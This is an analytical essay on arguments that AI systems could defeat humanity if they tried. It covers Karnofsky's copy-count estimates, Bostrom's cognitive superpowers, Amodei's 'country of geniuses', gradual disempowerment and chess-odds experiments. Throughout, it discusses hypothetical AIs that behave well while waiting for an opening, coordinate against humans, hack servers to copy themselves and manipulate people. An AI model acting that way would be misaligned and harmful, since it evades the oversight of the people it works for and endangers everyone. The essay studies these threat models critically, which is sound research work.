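# Arguments that AI could defeat humanity regardless of its motives

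## What does it mean to argue from ability and leave motives aside?

Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems would succeed if they set out to overpower all humans combined, while leaving open whether any AI system ever would set out to do so. This can be called an "argument from ability". The best-known example is Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same kind of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to an older version.

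Karnofsky was starting a series of posts on misaligned AI, that is, AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Many people, he wrote, readily imagine humans misusing AI but find the idea of AI itself going to war with humanity comical. So he began with the narrower point that AI of the kind he had in mind could defeat all of humanity combined if, for whatever reason, it pursued that goal. By "defeat" he means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. Subtle manipulation, mass unemployment and propaganda don't count. He regards the last two as real concerns, but not big enough to have drawn him away from helping people in low-income countries. An AI system that killed a million people would have caused a catastrophe without defeating humanity, and evidence that AI can kill a million people is at best partial evidence that it can defeat humanity.

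Karnofsky then asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans consistently build AI systems with human-like skills at research and planning, and that these systems coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity. He asks what would happen next and leaves the weird reason for later posts. Besides skill, the premise assumes that the systems try to overthrow humanity and that they do so together. The second part is the coordination assumption, that many AI systems would act jointly against humans rather than work at cross purposes or side with their owners. Karnofsky relies on it again when he answers the objection that rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, would hold each other in check. He replies that this balance is little help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together.

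The premise does not assume that AI is smarter than humans. Karnofsky's main case concerns human-level AI, which can do any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer, and he expects it to win through the number of its copies. Bostrom, by contrast, writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

Here, an attempt means a sustained effort by one or more AI systems to overpower humanity. A motive is whatever would lead a system to make the attempt, such as a goal it acquired in training, an instruction from a person, or a side effect of training that nobody would call a desire. A system can have a motive in this sense without hatred or consciousness. AI systems have the ability to overpower humanity if an attempt would succeed, whether or not they ever make one.

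### The locksmith next door

Suppose a locksmith lives next door to a family. If she tried to get into their house while they were away, she would be inside in two minutes. We can know this from her tools, her training and their lock, without knowing whether she will try or whether the family will be burgled. Most people live near somebody who could burgle them, and they sleep well more because of what they know about their neighbours than because of their locks.

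The same three claims turn up in arguments about AI: an attempt would succeed, an attempt will be made, defeat will happen. In terms of probability they fit together like this:

P(defeat) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(defeat given no attempt)

An argument from ability is only about the chance that an attempt to defeat humanity would succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 90%, and ignore any defeat that comes without an attempt. The chance of defeat is then 45% if the chance of an attempt is one in two, and 0.09% if it is one in a thousand. Somebody who accepts everything in Karnofsky's essay could hold either view.

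If AI systems would almost certainly fail in any attempt to defeat humanity, the risk from such attempts is small whatever the systems want. Developers can use this reasoning, called an inability argument, to defend the safety of a system. When they cannot, the case for safety depends more on the system's motives, or on what tests can show of them, which is its propensity, meaning how readily it behaves harmfully when it has the chance.

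The success rate that matters is the rate for attempts made at moments the AIs choose. A locksmith who means to burgle the family will wait until they go on holiday, and the AIs Karnofsky describes likewise behave well most of the time, until they see an opening to band together with a real chance of winning. Choosing the moment makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but it has no direct bearing on whether the AIs want to make one.

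### Two readings of "could"

The "could" in Karnofsky's title may mean only that there is some possible course of events in which AIs try to defeat humanity and win, or it may mean that they would win if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010, revised by John Maier and Sophie Kikkert in 2025) retells an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny that illustrates the difference. A hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. This shows that he could possibly hit it, but he still lacks the ability, and his next throw will probably miss.

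The stronger reading matches what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterexamples to both directions of this claim, and both kinds help in understanding the AI case.

Keith Lehrer describes a man with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one. Training might similarly leave an AI system incapable of forming a plan against humans, even though such a plan would work if the system somehow formed one. In ordinary speech, one might well say that this system cannot defeat humanity. An argument from ability still counts it as able, because it defines ability as what the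 system would achieve if it tried, and treats whatever prevents it from trying as a matter of motive. That is a legitimate stipulation, but people who hear that AI "is able to defeat us" will probably take this to mean more than the argument shows.

The other counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false of that putt, but she surely has the ability to make such putts. One response, which the encyclopedia credits to Jaster, is that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This suits the AI case better than a flat yes or no. People can then disagree about how high the proportion is and which situations are relevant, and a single failed attempt would not settle the matter.

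Even a low chance of success may be unsafe to ignore if AIs can keep trying and nobody can undo the result. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and there were a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts would not be independent. People would presumably tighten their defences after each failure, and the AIs might learn from it too.

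Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racquet, miles from any court, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. Similarly, a very capable AI system on a sealed computer may have the general ability to defeat humanity but lack the specific ability. Bostrom makes a related point about power, that judging what a superintelligence could achieve requires looking at the capabilities of competing agents as well as its own. The ability to defeat humanity therefore depends on both the AI system and the world it is in, including that world's servers, weapons and defenders, so the same system might have the ability in one year and lack it in another.

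Karnofsky's official statement is the weaker claim that an attack "could succeed" and that total defeat is "a real possibility". Elsewhere he goes further, for instance when he says that we would be in trouble if the premise came true. The fairest summary is probably that he claims a coordinated attempt would have a serious chance of success, which is stronger than saying success is merely possible but weaker than saying the attempt "would succeed".

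### Why ability comes first

Karnofsky starts with ability because he expects to miscommunicate, in pretty much any discussion of AI, with a reader who doesn't believe AI could defeat humanity. He describes the AI he worries about as powerful enough to do so. A reader who is picturing an office chatbot won't worry that it might acquire bad aims, and will be right not to, but Karnofsky is talking about a different machine.

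Karnofsky's later guide to his own writing, *Cold Takes on AI*, also puts ability before motives. Its list of key pieces on misaligned AI starts with the essay on ability, followed by "Why Would AI 'Aim' to Defeat Humanity?", on how trial-and-error training might produce systems whose aims include disempowering people. Karnofsky also makes the separate claim that ability alone is a reason to worry.

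The order seems sensible for teaching. But after reading a long essay that has them imagine an attempt in detail, readers may feel that one is likely, even though the essay gave no evidence for that.

Bostrom follows the same order and marks the move from ability to motives more carefully. In Chapter 6 of his book, he supposes that a superintelligent agent exists and "for some reason" wants to take control of the world, and he asks whether it could. Before describing a takeover, he leaves the question of how the agent would acquire such a motive to the next chapter. He ends the chapter by noting that "could" is different from "would", since someone might have great powers and choose not to use them. In Chapter 7 he turns to goals and defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents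 with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones.

The chapters don't separate ability from motive as cleanly as their titles suggest. At the end of chapter 5, before the chapter on power, Bostrom considers whether somebody with a lead big enough to take over the world would use it. He observes that human groups hold back because they are averse to risk, unsure how things will turn out, deterred by the cost of conquest and afraid that fellow conspirators will overthrow them in turn. He thinks these restraints would tend to be weaker for a superintelligence, which is a claim about what an AI would do, and so about motive.

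Karnofsky has to assume that the AIs would coordinate, because his attackers are a huge population of separate systems. Bostrom's central scenario doesn't need this assumption. It involves a single unified agent, which, he points out, has no fellow conspirators to fear.

### Two neighbouring arguments that also need no malice

An argument from ability does not require AI systems to be malicious, since a motive can be any cause of an attempt. Two other well-known arguments do not require malice either.

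One concerns an AI that is indifferent to people and pursues a goal of its own. Bostrom describes a superintelligence so sure that humans cannot interfere with it that it does not bother to target them. Within days or weeks it covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing facilities, and humanity dies because its habitat is gone. This is defeat, but the AI never tried to overpower anybody, so it belongs to the term for defeat without an attempt in the formula above. The scenario requires great power, arguably more than a deliberate attack would, since the AI must be able to ignore resistance. The argument for it also needs a claim about what the AI would want and how far it would go to get it, which an argument from ability does not include.

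The other is about a slow loss of human influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if AIs never coordinate to seek power. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, for example, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and income stops flowing mainly to workers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion.

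Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say over where the economy goes, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment comes near defeat in Karnofsky's sense, because it could lead to extinction. This argument does not require any AI system to be capable of defeating people, so a proof that every AI attempt to overpower humanity would fail would not refute it.

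*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of catastrophic AI risks, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, instead places Karnofsky among the writers who expect AI systems to seize control rapidly. That description fits the end of his scenario better than the middle. In the version he considers most natural, humans do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful because it is profitable, and the systems mostly do their jobs in the meantime. For a long time that world could look much like the early stages of gradual disempowerment, although its AIs would be waiting to attempt a takeover.

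## Could human-level AIs win by numbers?

Karnofsky thinks that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He pictures hundreds of millions of skilled remote workers, available soon after somebody builds the first one. His estimate comes from a single division in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and it changes a great deal with the inputs.

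### The division behind 300 million copies

Training an AI system, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Karnofsky compares this difference to the one between what Microsoft spent developing Windows and the cost of running Windows on one computer. A company that has just trained the first human-level AI must have had access to an enormous amount of hardware, and it can use that hardware to run copies of the AI once training ends.

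Computing of this kind comes in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. So the computing that went into training could instead run a copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

Dividing this by the roughly 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives about 317 million years of running time, so Karnofsky's company could run about 300 million copies for a year each. By his comparisons, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

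These comparisons may understate how much work the AIs could do. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000. If each copy works at a person's pace, 317 million copies can do the work of about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose figures to fit an AI that arrives around 2036, which is early by the report's estimates, rather than using its central estimates. He assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computing in the central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computing that the report expects a project to have in 2036. He says the central estimates would give even more copies.

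The central estimates give more copies, even though each copy takes more compute to run, because they also assume that training takes much more compute. In this calculation, if human-level AI is harder to train, its maker needs more hardware to train it and can use that hardware to run more copies once training is finished. Human-level AI developed early, on modest hardware, would therefore start with fewer copies.

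A copy-year is also an amount of work, so we can't tell from copy-years alone how many copies exist at once. If the company spread its training run over a year, the same hardware could then run 317 million copies at a time. If training took 100 days, the hardware must have been faster and could run nearly 1.2 billion.

### The same division with today's models

No known training run comes near 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each copy needs as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, that would run about 160,000 copies for a year, which is 1/2,000 of his figure and roughly the workforce of one large company.

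The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, but calls this speculative and gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Newer models may have used more than either. But an error of a factor of two or three in these figures hardly matters when the gap to Karnofsky's number is a factor of 2,000.

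| Training computing (FLOP) | Running cost of one copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30, Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4 | 10^14 | 48,000 |

The gap could close fairly soon. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would come a little under five years after Grok 4, around 2030. But growth may not continue at that rate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to the specification in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Doing 10^30 operations in a year would take sixteen million H100s running at full rated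 speed, which chips never reach in real training. At 2021 prices, the run would have cost roughly $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

Human-level AI could also require less than 10^30 FLOP. If 10^28 were enough, it would arrive years earlier, with enough compute for about 3 million copy-years.

Training runs are also becoming a worse guide to how many copies a company could run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its spending on computing for research was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Karnofsky's division would give the newer model a smaller potential population at a time when OpenAI had more computers than ever. It makes more sense to estimate how many workers a company could run from the hardware it has.

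### Counting from the hardware

Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had hardware equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips, and that it used around 44% of this to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. The share that ran models could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). From these figures and a separate estimate based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

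It is hard to convert tokens into an equivalent number of workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But models like GPT-5 write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every token of it uses computation. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens, while a person thinking for an hour would use about 30,000. Adjusting for this difference reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

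Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about one for every 700 people of working age in the world. The upper end of the interval matches Karnofsky's number, while the lower end is about the population of a mid-sized city. An older method, which divides the hardware's speed by a guess at the brain's speed (10^15 FLOP per second), gives only about 100,000 workers.

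These figures cover only tasks that AI could already do. Epoch states explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include many tasks that its models could not do at all.

The same data allow a rough check on Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. If GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, at 100 to 600 billion operations per token, then doing the work of one person takes between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Karnofsky's 10^14 is towards the upper end of this range. He took the figure from a report on a machine that had not been built, and it has held up rather well, at least for work that current models can do. His training figure is still a long way from anything that exists.

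Long reasoning could still change the ratio between the computing needed to train an AI and the computing needed to run it. Within limits, developers can get the same quality of answer from a model with less training if they let it think for longer. Suppose the first human-level AI needed a tenth of the training computing that Karnofsky assumes, and ten times as much to run. His 317 million copy-years would shrink to 3.2 million, because there would be a tenth of the computing available to run copies that each needed ten times as much. The effect need not always go this way. GPT-5, for example, translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take for the same job.

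Memory, rather than arithmetic, may limit how many copies can run at once. Each copy needs fast memory to hold the model and its notes on the task, and chips often sit waiting for memory. In an October 2026 estimate included in *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's running collection of its research, Jason Li finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. The 171 million figure is within a factor of two of Karnofsky's 300 million, on hardware that should exist almost a decade before his date. But Li counts the whole world's supply, while Karnofsky assumes a single company runs all 300 million copies, and an agent running on a leading model is not yet a human-level worker.

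### From millions to billions

Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as only a starting point. The copies can earn money by doing valuable work, and their owners can spend it on more hardware. The copies can also research how to get more out of each chip, which makes room for more copies to do more of this research. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He thinks most of his case rests on the claim that a hostile population with human-like skills, about as large as humanity or larger, is a problem for civilisation as a whole.

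He doesn't think humans would be safe if they deliberately kept the number of AIs small. The world would then be full of computers that could run human-level AI but weren't doing so, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for a spark. An AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself a few times could start earning money, rent more servers and run more copies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a company with human-level AI could try to buy a good deal of the computing now used for other things. After that, it would have to wait for factories to produce more. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the production of computing much further would take dramatic changes in the economy.

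Efficiency has improved much faster than hardware spending has grown. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Luke Emberson and David Roodman in the same Epoch AI collection. If the cost of running human-level AI fell at that rate, a budget that paid for 160,000 copies would pay for about 2 million equally good ones a year later. Mostly human researchers have achieved these gains. Karnofsky expects the improvement to speed up once AIs do the research, but there are good reasons to doubt this.

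The advantage of numbers depends partly on how well research divides up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a second team doing the same research as the first adds almost nothing, since a second copy of a blueprint is no use. Extra researchers help only if somebody can split the work into different useful pieces and put the results together. He imagines a factory that wants to double its productivity. It can't do so in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, build and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. AI research has the same problem, since many experiments are long series of computations in which each step depends on the one before.

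Copies of a single model also tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education. He expects this to produce a large one-off jump in the number of researchers who can work usefully at once, but not to remove the limit on that number.

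The other doubt is about computers for experiments. Economists have a formula for production that needs two inputs which replace each other poorly, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. Let C be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both set at 1 today. If they matter equally, the pace of progress is

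(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one replaces the other, and a negative ρ means poorly. With ρ = −0.2, adding labour without limit makes the second term vanish, and the pace approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. So even an infinite supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about 30 times if the experimental computing stayed the same. That is a real ceiling, but a high one, since at 30 times the present pace a year's progress takes 12 days. And nobody knows the true value of ρ for AI research.

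These limits apply to research more than to other things a hostile population of AIs might do. A million copies could each try to persuade a different person or search a different program for security holes, but they couldn't divide up the design of a new weapon as easily. Extra copies would therefore help far more with persuasion and hacking than with weapon design.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

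In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027. It has, say, 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to take ten mental actions for each one of ours. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state when this country appears.

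Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system that can use a computer in every way a person can, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment or robots through the internet, though it has no body. He expects the hardware used to train it to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, but acknowledges that the physical world may slow them down. The copies can work separately or together.

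Amodei thinks that such a country, if it decided to take over the world, would have "a fairly good shot" at succeeding, whether by military force or by gaining influence over everyone else. He then turns to the separate question of how likely it would be to choose this.

With 50 million minds at ten times our speed, the country can do as much thinking as 500 million people, which is in the same range as Karnofsky's starting population. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario from 2025, reaches a similar result by a different method. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Given Li's range of 33 to 171 million agents worldwide, a total of 50 million looks possible by then, though high for a single data centre.

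But population size matters less to Amodei's argument than to Karnofsky's. South Korea has about 50 million people, many of them very skilled, and security advisers don't worry that it will conquer the world. Amodei's imagined country is frightening because its inhabitants are more capable and faster than we are. Without those advantages, there would be little to fear from it, whereas Karnofsky's argument is meant to work even if the AIs are no more capable than humans.

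Amodei says that the world has worried about the same thing with human countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. This precedent supports the adviser's alarm better than it supports the claim of a "fairly good shot". Germany had armies, factories and a larger population than Amodei's imaginary country, and a coalition of other states still beat it. He would presumably answer that Germany did not have 50 million geniuses working ten times as fast as its enemies' scientists. That may well be right, but the argument then depends entirely on what such minds could achieve, which he does not estimate.

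He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots or build their own. He also doubts that they need a physical presence, since people often carry out the wishes of someone they have never met. This is plausible for ordinary business, but it is much less clear whether it would still work once people knew whom they were working for.

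### Can anyone afford the copies, and use them?

When Karnofsky first published his calculation, some readers asked whether the company that trained the AI would have any money left to run it. If the company owns its computers, it can use them to run copies once training ends. But if it rents them and spends 99% of its budget on training, it can afford only about a hundredth as much computing to run copies. With Karnofsky's figures, that is still enough to run about 3 million copies for a year, which is comparable to the workforce of a large company but too few to rival humanity.

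Karnofsky agreed that training the first such model might use up all its developer's resources. But investors who paid for a speculative project once would probably pay the same again after it had succeeded. And as computing gets cheaper, somebody will soon have twice the resources that training takes. This seems a good reply, and current practice at AI companies strengthens it. OpenAI, for example, already sets aside a large share of its hardware for running models. The copies could also cover their own costs. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 can be done by GPT-5 for $1 to $10.

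A human-level AI might have to keep learning while it works, as people do. If that learning cost anything like the original training, running a copy would no longer be much cheaper than training one. But one copy could pass what it learned to all the others, so the company wouldn't have to pay for the same learning 300 million times.

It is harder to say what 300 million new workers would do. If a commodity trading firm gained a million new staff overnight, someone would have to write job descriptions, decide who reports to whom and stop them all from phoning the same customers. A million drones watching over a city may be easier to manage than a thousand analysts, because the drones all do roughly the same thing. But companies would have some time to prepare, since weaker AI will be in use for years beforehand, and more capable AIs could manage the others.

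Much valuable work also requires slow steps in the physical world. A new drug needs years of patient trials and then regulatory approval. For a new machine, people have to build and test prototypes. The developer of the first human-level AI might have a lead of only six months to two years over its competitors, and most inventions the AI's copies made in that time would still be designs when the lead ended. The developer could raise money against those inventions, or concentrate on software and trading, which involve less waiting.

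For an argument from ability, this means that growth from millions to billions of AIs would be slower and less steady than Karnofsky suggests, because the money for new hardware has to come from work that somebody finds useful. But AIs making a coordinated attempt to defeat humanity would not need the trading firm's manager to find them jobs. They would have to organise themselves, which is the problem Trammell raises, but they might be good at it. They also might not need hundreds of millions of copies. Epoch AI estimates that all the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people. If a few million copies were enough for an attempt to succeed, the difficulty of employing the rest would not matter.

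### What "human-level" leaves open

The abilities of AI systems have so far been uneven, whereas "human-level" suggests a machine about as good as a person at everything. Current models beat nearly everybody at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. In Karnofsky's sense, a system isn't human-level while it remains weak at anything an office worker does. By the time developers fix the last such weakness, the system will probably be far better than people at most other things, so there may never be a large population of merely human-level AIs.

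This mostly strengthens Karnofsky's argument, because it makes the attackers stronger than he assumed. He says the argument doesn't need superintelligence, but it can accommodate some. The unevenness could also weaken the attackers, though. If an AI lacks a skill that a takeover requires, such as keeping to a plan for months or noticing a trap, then so does every copy of it, whereas three hundred million people chosen at random would include many who had the skill. Defenders who found the weakness in one copy would also have found it in all the others.

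"Human-level" could mean the ability of an average worker or of a great physicist. Karnofsky suggests that each AI copy might have skills like those of unusually well-paid people, including scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. His claim that the copies would amass resources quickly depends on this assumption, which is much stronger than assuming they match the average worker.

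### The people on another planet

Karnofsky offers an analogy for readers who can't take attackers without bodies seriously. He imagines a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AIs too.

The people on the other planet couldn't physically attack anyone here, but they could steal money, break into computers, spread lies and hire people here to do things for them. Anyone who accepts this can't reject the danger from AIs just because they are software without bodies.

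In other ways, the two cases differ. The people on the other planet have their own farms, power stations and weapons, which we cannot reach, and they can take as long as they like. AIs would at first depend on electricity and chips that humans supply, in buildings that humans can walk into. Whether they could escape that position depends on what servers and allies they could get, but the analogy assumes they have already escaped it. It also assumes that all the AIs are on the same side from the start.

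AIs would also have advantages that the other planet lacks. We could cut our link with the planet and be no worse off than before we found it. But in the future Karnofsky considers most likely, AIs do much of the world's work, so cutting them off would halt companies and perhaps armies. We would also have given AIs the passwords they need to do their jobs, which no sensible person would give to a hostile planet.

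The analogy also starts with a population comparable to the world's, whereas Karnofsky has to argue that the number of AIs would grow that large. Using Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI's hardware in 2025, the other planet would have about 7 million inhabitants, roughly as many as Hong Kong. Seven million skilled and hostile people with nothing else to do could cause terrible damage through the internet, but it is much harder to believe that they could kill, enslave or contain everyone on Earth.

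Even a very large population wouldn't obviously be enough. China has about 1.4 billion people, including millions of engineers, as well as factories, a large army and nuclear weapons, yet few people think it could defeat the rest of humanity combined. If Karnofsky's AIs had only numbers and human-level skill, they would seem to be weaker than China, which at least has territory. But their population can also multiply within months, and they would be inside the companies, governments and perhaps weapons systems of everyone they would have to defeat. China would be much harder to beat if most of the staff in every other country's banks and defence ministries secretly worked for it.

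## Could superior intelligence win by means nobody can foresee?

Even a hostile population the size of China's probably couldn't defeat everyone else with ordinary human skills. Some writers think a single superintelligence could, because it would be much better than people at everything that matters in a conflict. They don't claim to know how it would win. They compare humanity to an amateur playing a strong chess program, who will lose even though nobody can say which moves will beat him.

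### The argument from quality

Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence*, and its best-known defenders today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With its premises spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. If one side in a contest of skill is far enough ahead, we can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.
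2. A struggle for control of the world is a contest of skill, and the skills that decide it can go far beyond the human level.
3. A superintelligence would be so far ahead in these skills that its lead would outweigh everything that humans have and it lacks, such as armies, money and legal rights.
4. So a superintelligence that tried to defeat humanity would almost certainly succeed.

Bostrom writes that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. So he instead lists six tasks where skill would matter: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A system that is good enough at one of these has what he calls a cognitive superpower, and a full superintelligence would have all six. He adds that any scenario people can write down gives only a lower limit on what a superintelligence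 could achieve, since it would probably think of something better.

Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism first published in 2022. He claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with a moderately good connection to the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming capabilities independent of human infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect a superintelligence to defeat us as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. According to Adler's review of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they think it is hard to predict the steps by which a superintelligence would win, because small differences in the world could change them completely. They consider the outcome easy to predict, just as we can tell that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without tracing its molecules.

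### Chess with missing pieces

Chess ratings put numbers on the idea that a gap in skill predicts the winner. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and a draw counts as half a win, then

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal applied this to a game against the program Stockfish. The blogger is a casual player rated about 1,100, and Stockfish is rated about 3,549, so the blogger's chance of winning was around one in 1.3 million.

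But that chance assumes both sides start with the same pieces, and an AI attacking humanity would start with far less than its opponent. So titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces. Stockfish lost about nine games in ten without its queen, the strongest piece, and won about half without two bishops. With only a rook missing, it won nearly every time, and titotal needed around fifty games to beat it once. By the rating formula, removing the queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. Anyone who considered only the gap in skill would have expected Stockfish to win all of these games.

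Stockfish is an unusually poor program for this test because it chooses the moves that are best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses if the opponent replies perfectly, so its method gives little preference to moves that would confuse a person. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that programs do far better if they model their opponent as a strong but fallible human. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) describes such programs, which volunteers built from the open-source engine Leela.

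*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela played without its queen, in games of a minute or two. In slightly longer games, he lost 14–2 when Leela was missing a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it was missing a rook. He was surprised that the rook made so little difference.

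People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast games with a tournament in which each player had an hour and a half. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of another slow match, against a grandmaster.

| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Source |
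| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | Players with online ratings above 3,000 | 1 minute | 338, 50, 58 | Blass |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Slow games | 1, 5, 2 | Blass |

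The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even in slow games against Leela playing without a rook. The grandmasters who lost fast games at the same handicap were rated well above that. People should likewise fare better against an AI if they have weeks to respond to its moves rather than minutes.

The slow games also show how hard it is to use an advantage. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela, which was playing without a rook, with less than 97% accuracy as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost at 92%. A position that is a certain win in theory can still be too difficult for the player to win. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, says an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a good club player and maybe 50 to the average eight-year-old. If this carries over to a conflict with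 a superintelligent AI, armies and data centres would protect humanity only as far as people know how to use them against that AI.

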